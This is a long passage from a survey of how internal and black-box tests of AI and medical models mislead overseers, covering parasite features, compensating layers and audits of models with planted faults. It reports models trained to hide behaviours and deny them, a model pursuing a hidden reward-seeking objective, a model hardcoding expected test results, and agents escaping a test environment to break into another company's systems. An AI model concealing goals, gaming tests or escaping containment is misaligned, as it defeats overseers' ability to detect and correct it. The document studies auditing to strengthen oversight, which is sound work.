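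Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The interchange accuracy in the layers concerned was between 0.0 and 4.2 per cent, while the model itself got 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They interpret an accuracy of about 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had used a more lenient measure, which records how far an intervention shifts the gap between the two names' scores, even if the model's answer stays the same.

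Makelov and colleagues also consider another description of the A and B direction. The layer might contain two real pathways that normally cancel, like the furnace and the cold weather, and the intervention might change only one of them. They find this unlikely because their results suggest that such a pair would have to exist in nearly every layer between two communicating parts of a model.

I think the disagreement matters less for an overseer than it may seem. Shifting A and B really does control the toy network's output, but an overseer who deleted them to close the pathway from input to output would leave that pathway fully working.

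### Parasite features

Wu and colleagues' objection concerns directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error that does not depend on such directions. Its thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are"). The neuron equals −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

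Suppose the model also has a direction for grammatical number, with a value of −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and that it writes a plural verb whenever this value is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so their activations differ by 2 in the gender neuron and by 0 in number. If an alignment map picks out the direction halfway between gender and number, swapping the value along that direction from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 to both gender and number. Number moves from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "the man are". A researcher who looked only at the swaps would conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

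The study calls this a *parasite feature*. It links a direction that discriminates between inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. For any linear map with one swapped coordinate, an interchange has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\; h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}} \rangle\, w,$$

where $h$ stands for a layer's activations. The intervention reads the difference between two inputs along $r$ and writes a proportional change along $w$. A rotation, the kind of map that distributed alignment search normally uses, forces $r$ and $w$ to be the same direction. A general linear map can read gender alone and write a large change in number. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. The two directions may be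 perpendicular and concern unrelated things. Rotations can produce parasites too, but only under stricter conditions.

They then looked for parasites in real models, without adding any neurons. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, which made it only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. They trained these maps to make the models use plural verbs with feminine subjects and singular verbs with masculine ones, a rule that no competent model of English follows. In Pythia-1b, the swaps had strong effects in many layers. In Qwen2-1.5b, swaps in the best layer raised the odds of the intended verb form by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map gave factors of 12 to 13, which may mean that rotations find parasites there as well.

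Nobody would believe that gender rule, so finding it does little harm. The addition task, which included the sums 27 + 64 and 18 + 11, is more worrying. It used Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right and could plausibly contain a carry variable. Researchers had proposed looking for one in a published benchmark, but rotations had failed to find it. The more flexible map succeeded, so a researcher who stopped there could have announced the discovery.

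The researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, such as 3 or 7. No method of addition works like this, yet the swaps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. Deleting the two coordinates that the original map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.1. The geometry was consistent with these results. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the two-coordinate space, while moving along the other diagonal changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated the inputs could also steer the output.

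This is good evidence that the map had not found the variable the model uses to add, but the model may still encode a carry variable non-linearly.

### More than one explanation for a single network

An inspector who opened the casings of the two differently wired boiler alarms described earlier could see which relays each one had. With a neural network, even complete knowledge of the wiring may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They tried two methods of finding a unique explanation, and neither succeeded.

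Some researchers start from the network. They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that reproduces the behaviour, and then interpret what each part does. In experiments, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and even a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. Several algorithms matched the same network under interventions, and the same algorithm matched different parts of the network.

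These explanations met the field's own standards, so careless testing did not cause the ambiguity. As with the alarms, the ambiguity matters only if the explanations imply different results when someone changes the network, and in that case the overseer can make the change and see which result occurs. But nobody can list all the alternative explanations for a large network, so a researcher who finds one that passes will usually not know how many others would have passed too.

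### Real pathways that look unimportant

All the errors so far make a pathway appear where the network has none in ordinary use. The opposite error arises when researchers remove part of a network to find out whether it matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed a layer by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt.

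They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer directly adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The *total effect* is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and the later layers are rerun without it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

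Later layers compensated when the researchers removed one attention layer (a layer that brings in information from other words). A later attention layer increased its contribution, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

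For example, one layer might add 10 points to the score of "baseball" and another might add 4. If later layers make up for 7 of the 10 points when the first layer is removed, but none of the 4 when the second is removed, then removing the first lowers the score by 3 points and removing the second lowers it by 4. An overseer who ranked layers by the damage from removing them would rank the larger contributor below the smaller one. The same problem limits the evidence against the carry feature, since a small drop in accuracy could in principle mean that other parts of the model took over. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is one reason the results for other amounts matter so much.

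An overseer can expose compensation by recording what the later layers contribute before and after the removal, or by holding those contributions at their original values. Both methods require access to the whole network. An overseer who can only delete a part and read the final output would see just the 3 points.

Why networks behave this way is unclear. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, which had earlier been suggested as the cause because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would also make backups useful, but they did not test this.

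### Layers that undo each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a pattern related to compensation after damage in undisturbed models. This matters because nobody removes layers when a model is in use, so compensation after damage could be limited to laboratory experiments. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running total. In five of the seven model families they examined, the vector from one layer tended to point partly against the vector from the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. For comparison, two random vectors in a space with 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach even −0.1. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on.

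The researchers then scaled one layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added some of the missing content back, most clearly in the early layers. The researchers caution that this last response may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, because removal puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use.

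The next layer's correction was selective, cancelling some components of the vector almost completely and strengthening others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several readings of a word and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. For the last three digits of 1,808,202, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only one. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly.

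The measured pattern is already a problem for an overseer who monitors a single layer, because a linear probe might find a dangerous concept that the next layer is about to erase, causing a false alarm. The pattern may also explain why researchers who steer a model by amplifying a feature often have to amplify it far beyond its normal range, although that link is still a conjecture. If a small change to a feature at one layer has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the feature has no influence.

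### Making internal tests mean something

None of this makes white-box access useless. The trouble comes when an overseer treats high accuracy on one kind of intervention as proof.

The easiest safeguard is to restrict the alignment map and then check that the restricted map fails where it should. An overseer can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, or to a rule that the network could not plausibly follow. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the real question is weak evidence. The carry map failed this check when it changed answers by 7 as easily as by 10. Sutter and colleagues advise using only linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, a researcher has to compare maps of different complexity and make a judgement.

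Another safeguard is to test the map on interventions unlike those used to train it. In the mango task, the non-linear maps did well on new sentences about names from the training data, but their accuracy collapsed on new names, apparently because they had memorised facts about particular names.

Testing on held-out words does not catch every error. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama described its sentiment as positive or negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that were absent from the training set, yet the swaps still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The new words did not expose the error because the map only needs the model to separate food from entertainment and to have a direction that steers sentiment, and the model still did both.

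This is a good reason to use several methods together, as long as they can fail in different ways. Swaps show that a direction can control the output. Removing the direction tests whether the network needs it, and measuring the later layers shows whether they compensated for the loss. Makelov and colleagues, for example, found a direction for the order of the names where earlier work on GPT-2's circuit had led them to expect one, then confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's parts. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria.

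After an overseer finds where a network holds a concept, retraining may produce a copy that arranges the same information differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show when the finding survives for concepts that occupy a *block*, a group of coordinates that belong together. Some training methods provably recover each block as a whole but leave its internal coordinates arbitrary. The paper proves that this arbitrariness does not matter if the overseer always intervenes on complete blocks. Any reversible change within the blocks preserves the causal meaning of every concept built on them, even if the coordinates also move to new positions, as long as the overseer tracks which coordinates belong to which concept. A change that mixes blocks always breaks at least one possible set of concepts, though a particular set may survive.

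A two-variable example shows how mixing concepts can make an intervention fail. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each be 0 or 1 and stand for separate concepts. A retrained copy stores $X_2$ as before, but it replaces $X_1$ with $Y_1$, which is 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ and 0 when they agree. No information is lost, but an overseer who sets $Y_1$ to 0, believing this switches off $X_1$, makes $X_1$ equal to $X_2$. If $X_2$ is 1, this sets $X_1$ to 1. To switch $X_1$ off reliably, the overseer would have to read $X_2$ before each intervention and set $Y_1$ to match.

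Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between independently trained networks in a small synthetic experiment and report that the intended effects approximately survived. Nobody has shown that the features researchers extract from large language models form blocks of this kind. The theorem also assumes that each block matches its concept in the original network, and that the list of concepts includes the one that could cause harm.

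## Audits of models with planted faults

An auditor of a real model seldom learns what the audit missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and give the model to an auditor who does not know what the fault is. They can then count how often the auditor finds it, and repeat the audit with more access or different tools. They can also include models with no planted fault and count the false alarms.

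An audit of a model with planted faults measures how well the auditor detects the kinds of fault researchers thought to plant, not how many real models have faults. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because they tend to be large and the training that installs them can leave traces throughout the network. They may be harder to find when researchers have trained the model to deny them.

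### One flaw in each of 24 stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of these eight clean models and gave each copy a different kind of flaw.

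| Kind of flaw | Example | Runs in which the auditor found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | risk too low for women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | risk jumps above the age of 69 | 24 of 24 |

The subgroup and step flaws changed the log-odds by 1. The log-odds of a risk $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so subtracting 1 lowers a risk of 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

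The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code to query a stroke model with invented patients and get the predicted log-odds, but it had no access to the model's weights or to patient records. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and put it first on its list of problems in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the smallest of the planted reversals. Since the three runs on each model always agreed, we can treat them as one result, which makes 23 successes on 24 models and a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent for the success rate.

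A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, also using only queries. They had designed it around the three kinds of flaw and given it a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so neither result shows how well an auditor would do without being told what kinds of flaw to expect.

### A long list of problems

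Astra reported 1,132 problems in its 96 runs, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them with a program. A reported step or subgroup passed if the model's average behaviour shifted in the reported direction by at least 0.25 in log-odds. Of the 1,089 checkable reports, 655 (60 per cent) failed.

| What the failed reports described | Number |
|---|---|
| a real feature in the right direction, but below the threshold | 412 |
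| something true for at least 5 per cent of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| nothing that the researchers could find in the model | 164 |

Nearly all of the first group were small steps in models built from decision trees, whose predictions always change in steps. So most of the failed reports were trivial rather than invented, though Liu and Yang chose these three classes after seeing the results.

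Astra reported more problems in the clean models than in the flawed ones, with an average of 17 per run against 10. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem on the list passed the check in only six of those. An overseer could therefore learn little about whether a model was flawed just from Astra reporting a problem. This is easy to remedy in this setting, because a program can test every report with further queries before a person reads it.

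### Why queries were enough

The stroke models have only 25 inputs, and 21 of them are yes-or-no questions. To test for a reversed risk factor, an auditor can invent a patient, change that one factor and see which way the prediction moves. Testing subgroups defined by three "yes" answers takes only a little more work. There are 1,330 ways to choose three of the 21 questions, and if the auditor sets each answer by tossing a coin, any given three are all "yes" in about one invented patient out of eight. A few thousand invented patients therefore include hundreds from every subgroup.

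This also means that a fault that affects few patients can still show up in many queries. One planted reversal affected only unconscious patients, about 1 per cent of those in the training data, so a passive observer would have seen about one such case in every hundred patients. Astra found the reversal in all three runs.

Input names also help auditors. People expect drowsiness after a stroke to raise the risk, so a model in which it lowers the risk is obviously wrong. If the same input were labelled only "input 3", an auditor could measure its effect just as precisely but would have no reason to object to it.

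Liu and Yang also ran audits of the two clean neural networks in which Astra had the weights. They compared the *surrogates* Astra wrote, which are explicit formulas meant to reproduce a model's predictions. The surrogates accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' log-odds when Astra had the weights and 94.7 per cent when it did not. This comparison measures how well Astra could describe a network, not how well it could find a flaw. Liu and Yang had added the planted flaws to the models' outputs, so the flaws were not in the weights.

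Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), fills part of that gap. They trained a small network on simulated records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network learned this fault from the data, so the fault was in its weights. When Astra could run calculations, it found the subgroup in all three runs with the weights and in all three with predictions alone. When it had the weights but could not run calculations, it declined to answer under one set of instructions and found the subgroup in two of three runs under another, both times with the wrong age limit. The network had only 209 weights, so the result may not extend to large ones.

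### Language models that keep a secret

No auditor can test every input to a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 words. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The auditor was a smaller language model, which was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the specific secret.

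The most successful black-box methods changed the format of the conversation that the model had to continue. The white-box methods translated the model's activations into words or labelled features. When the auditor questioned the models directly about their secrets, the results were as follows:

| What the model conceals | Best black-box methods | White-box methods |
|---|---|---|
| an encoded instruction that it follows | over 90% success | better than reading the replies alone, but below the best black-box methods |
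| the user's gender | over 90% success | the same |
| a secret word that it gives hints about | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |

Cywiński and colleagues explain the weakness of the white-box methods by noting that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not be in the activations. On ordinary questions, whose answers did depend on the secret, information from the activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. An auditor with white-box access therefore still has to choose inputs that make the model use the secret.

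In an earlier draft, the white-box methods looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the models on the secret word and the user's gender without any unrelated conversations, and the models' activations became biased towards the secret. After the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, most of the white-box methods' success with the secret word disappeared.

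### Auditors with different access

A test with human auditors favoured deeper access. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to earn high scores from the program that graded its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not. But this comparison cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, and only one team worked without either.

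Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated auditor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to confess to its behaviour. The auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses per run.

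The auditor found the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools, all black-box, used another model to generate many varied inputs and raised the rate to between 52 and 58 per cent. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the rate to 22 per cent. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

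How the researchers installed and concealed the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. On models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, which learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind added more than about 2 points.

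### Rare triggers and missing hypotheses

One of the 14 behaviours appeared only in conversations with researchers from the AI company Anthropic, whose work the model always praised. The auditor rarely found this behaviour through ordinary conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. Several of those tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably did not include the trigger, and more prompts of the same kind would not have helped.

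The auditor solved the problem with a black-box tool that got the model to write typical user messages. Many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Evidence is not much use to an auditor who has no idea what it might mean. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool turned up a good clue, active features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In the stroke audits, by contrast, the instructions had already narrowed the possible faults to three kinds, so Astra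 only had to work out which inputs were involved.

### When more queries are no substitute for access

In a study published on 25 November 2026, Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together on three tasks. The value of access depended on the task.

The first task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor had enough computing power, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the difference in average predictions is defined entirely by the classifier's outputs.

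The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that they rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries it made. Access to the model's numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05 more. The first layer probably helps because it still resembles the input, so the auditor can compare it with the query.

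All the successful black-box audits described above relied on the owner to return the model's real outputs. In the simulation, the dishonest developer passed on the other input's activations unaltered. A developer could try to fabricate activations too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a single answer.

In the third task, detectors had to recognise lies told by four large language models. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added almost nothing. A detector trained on 100 transcripts with that layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. But the detectors were trained on one kind of lie, and with full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. More access made the detectors worse at recognising lies in which a model under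 pressure chose a different answer from its usual one.

### Planted faults compared with natural ones

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way a fault is planted affects the audit. They used seven training methods to give small language models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the quirks appeared about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others. The tools often did worst when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. They also did badly on models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

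Black-box audits can also depend on how the fault was planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained medical language models to have a bias about patients' sex, age or race, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. Across 163 of these models, an automated auditor that could only ask questions did better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). White-box tools helped with the racial bias, but one of them made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Every audit began with ten answers that showed the bias, so the auditor never had to discover the trigger.

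*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that nobody planted. The researchers searched ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to look for its causes. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because it relied on the misleading variable names "max" and "min" instead of following the arithmetic. When the researchers renamed the variables "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

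They then asked other language models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three white-box tools that had helped in earlier audits of planted faults did not improve these predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output included a causal link between the two for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test excluded interventions. An auditor with black-box access could have made the edit and looked at the result, although the hard part is thinking of the edit to try.

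### What outside auditors can use in 2026

Few outside auditors work under conditions as good as those in the stroke study. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that most outside assessments of leading AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. They propose four levels of assurance and say that current practice reaches the lowest at best. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

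Some companies give outside evaluators more access than this, but Charnock and colleagues note that two organisations had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Companies resist giving more access because they fear leaks of trade secrets and private data. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as on-site document rooms and temporary accounts, could reduce the risk.

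Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved.

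## Hidden pathways found in medical systems

Hospitals in the United States use commercial software to choose which patients get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, including their age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent. Nobody had planted a fault in the software, and its makers had deliberately left race out of the inputs.

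The programme was for patients with the greatest need for care, but the software predicted their medical costs for the coming year. Cost is a reasonable stand-in for need, because sicker people generally receive more care. But patients who are equally ill do not all receive the same care. At this hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The causal pathway ran as follows:

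$$\text{less access to care} \rightarrow \text{lower spending} \rightarrow \text{lower score} \rightarrow \text{less chance of extra help}$$

Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure why spending was lower. Because all the patients had insurance, the researchers cite studies of other barriers, such as transport and demands from work, and of discrimination and mistrust of doctors.

### Equal scores, unequal health

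An auditor who compared the scores with later costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black-box access would probably not have helped, because there was no race input to change and the software predicted its target well. The problem was how cost relates to health among real patients, which no query to the software could reveal.

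Obermeyer and colleagues exposed it by linking the scores to medical records, which measured health separately, and comparing Black and White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at equal scores. Patients with the same score form a fibre, like the boiler states behind the code "normal", and patients in the same fibre had different needs.

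To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score level. When the simulation instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic illnesses at each level, the share was 26.9 per cent.

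### The same inputs with a different target

The claims data contained enough information to do better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only what the models had to predict. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
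|---|---|---|---|
| total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted every outcome reasonably well, so an overseer could have defended any of them on accuracy. Yet the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first row to the last. This concealment is systematic, as the opening section uses the term, because more claims data would only make the model better at predicting cost.

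The manufacturer confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

A later method may help catch such targets before anyone builds the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested it on the same scenario with a sample of 1,024 patients and used it to choose the least biased of the three targets. This was possible only because the data already included a better target than cost.

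### Race in medical scans

Race can also enter a prediction through medical images, though less obviously. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. They measured accuracy by AUC, which scores how well a network ranks members of a group above non-members (guessing gives 0.5). The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they also worked on scans from other hospitals.

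The researchers then checked whether simpler facts about the patients could explain this:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| body-mass index | 0.55 |
| diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| breast density and age | 0.61 |
| age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

Differences in bone density did not explain it either, since the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95 after the researchers removed that information from chest X-rays. Networks trained on scans from a single hospital or type of equipment still worked. In most cases, networks were nearly as accurate with only one ninth of the image. Some succeeded even on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable.

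Gichoya and colleagues never found the feature that reveals race, so a designer cannot simply crop it out. They allow that a combination of the factors they tested might contribute. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), researchers have recovered race even from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, without the pixels' positions.

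Other kinds of image give weaker results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and did not transfer reliably between institutions. It traced the race predictions to known confounders, a kind of explanation that Gichoya and colleagues had ruled out for X-rays. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of 1.3 million tissue slides, the average AUC was 0.66 for race and 0.83 for sex.

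### Contained in the representation or used in the diagnosis

A network that diagnoses disease can contain information about race without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* by separating the encoder from the final layer, which weighs the encoder's features to reach a diagnosis. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, and the final layer adds them to get a disease score. Patients with the outputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4. If race is related to the difference between the numbers, an auditor can train a new layer to subtract them and predict race from the result. That is not evidence that the original layer, which only adds, relies on race.

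To find out what a diagnosis uses, researchers can remove an attribute from the representation, retrain the final layer and see how much accuracy falls. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient attributes with six encoders, using 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Three of the attributes show how far apart the two measurements can be:

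| Attribute | AUC of a linear probe that reads it | Average loss in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The removal was only linear, and a small neural network could still recover race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. The results therefore apply to diagnoses made by a linear final layer. Kim and colleagues also removed non-linear traces in a further check on five attributes. Sex and race again mattered least, though their effect did not disappear.

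A loss in accuracy can be misleading too. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, so removing age from a representation may also remove signs of the disease. To distinguish this overlap from a shortcut, Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. Removing them should then no longer reduce accuracy if the classifier had relied on them as a shortcut, but should still reduce it if they share image features with the disease.

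Sharma tested 12 combinations of encoder, dataset and disease in retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Removing age and sex initially lowered the AUC in every case, by up to 0.09. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest that the test can reliably detect, so shortcuts were the best explanation throughout. (One dataset was so small that Sharma matched its patients only by age.)

The same study shows that a shortcut can grow while accuracy barely changes. Sharma partly retrained one of the encoders on a small set of retinal photographs in which the healthy people were younger than the patients. The AUC for glaucoma went from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. An overseer who checked only accuracy would have missed this increase, which makes false alarms more likely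 for healthy older people.

Like Kim and colleagues, Sharma found that chest X-ray classifiers use age, but their results differ on sex. Sharma attributes part of the loss in detecting an enlarged heart to sex, whereas Kim and colleagues found almost no loss from removing it. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Sharma's sex effect was at most 0.008, and an effect that small on one disease could disappear in an average over ten findings. Sharma did not test race, so the strongest evidence here that diagnoses depend little on race comes from one hospital's X-rays.

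### Error rates and changes of hospital

Kim and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their losses depended on how strongly an attribute and a finding were associated in the hospital's own records. A classifier that relies on an attribute may therefore make different errors on different patient populations.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined this with 3,456 networks trained on X-rays from the same Boston hospital. The more easily age, sex or race could be read from a network, the more its rate of missed disease tended to differ between groups, with reported correlations from 0.59 to 0.82. This suggests that the networks used demographic shortcuts, but something else in training could have affected both quantities. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev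 and colleagues, 2023) tests for shortcuts more directly by varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute and measuring whether fairness changes with it.

Several training methods reduced the differences between groups in Boston with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes a network trained on Stanford X-rays that wrongly cleared sick men and women about equally often at Stanford. On the Boston X-rays, it wrongly cleared sick women 3.2 percentage points more often than sick men. Across 42 settings, choosing the networks that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller differences between groups at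 new hospitals than choosing those that had been fairest where they were trained.

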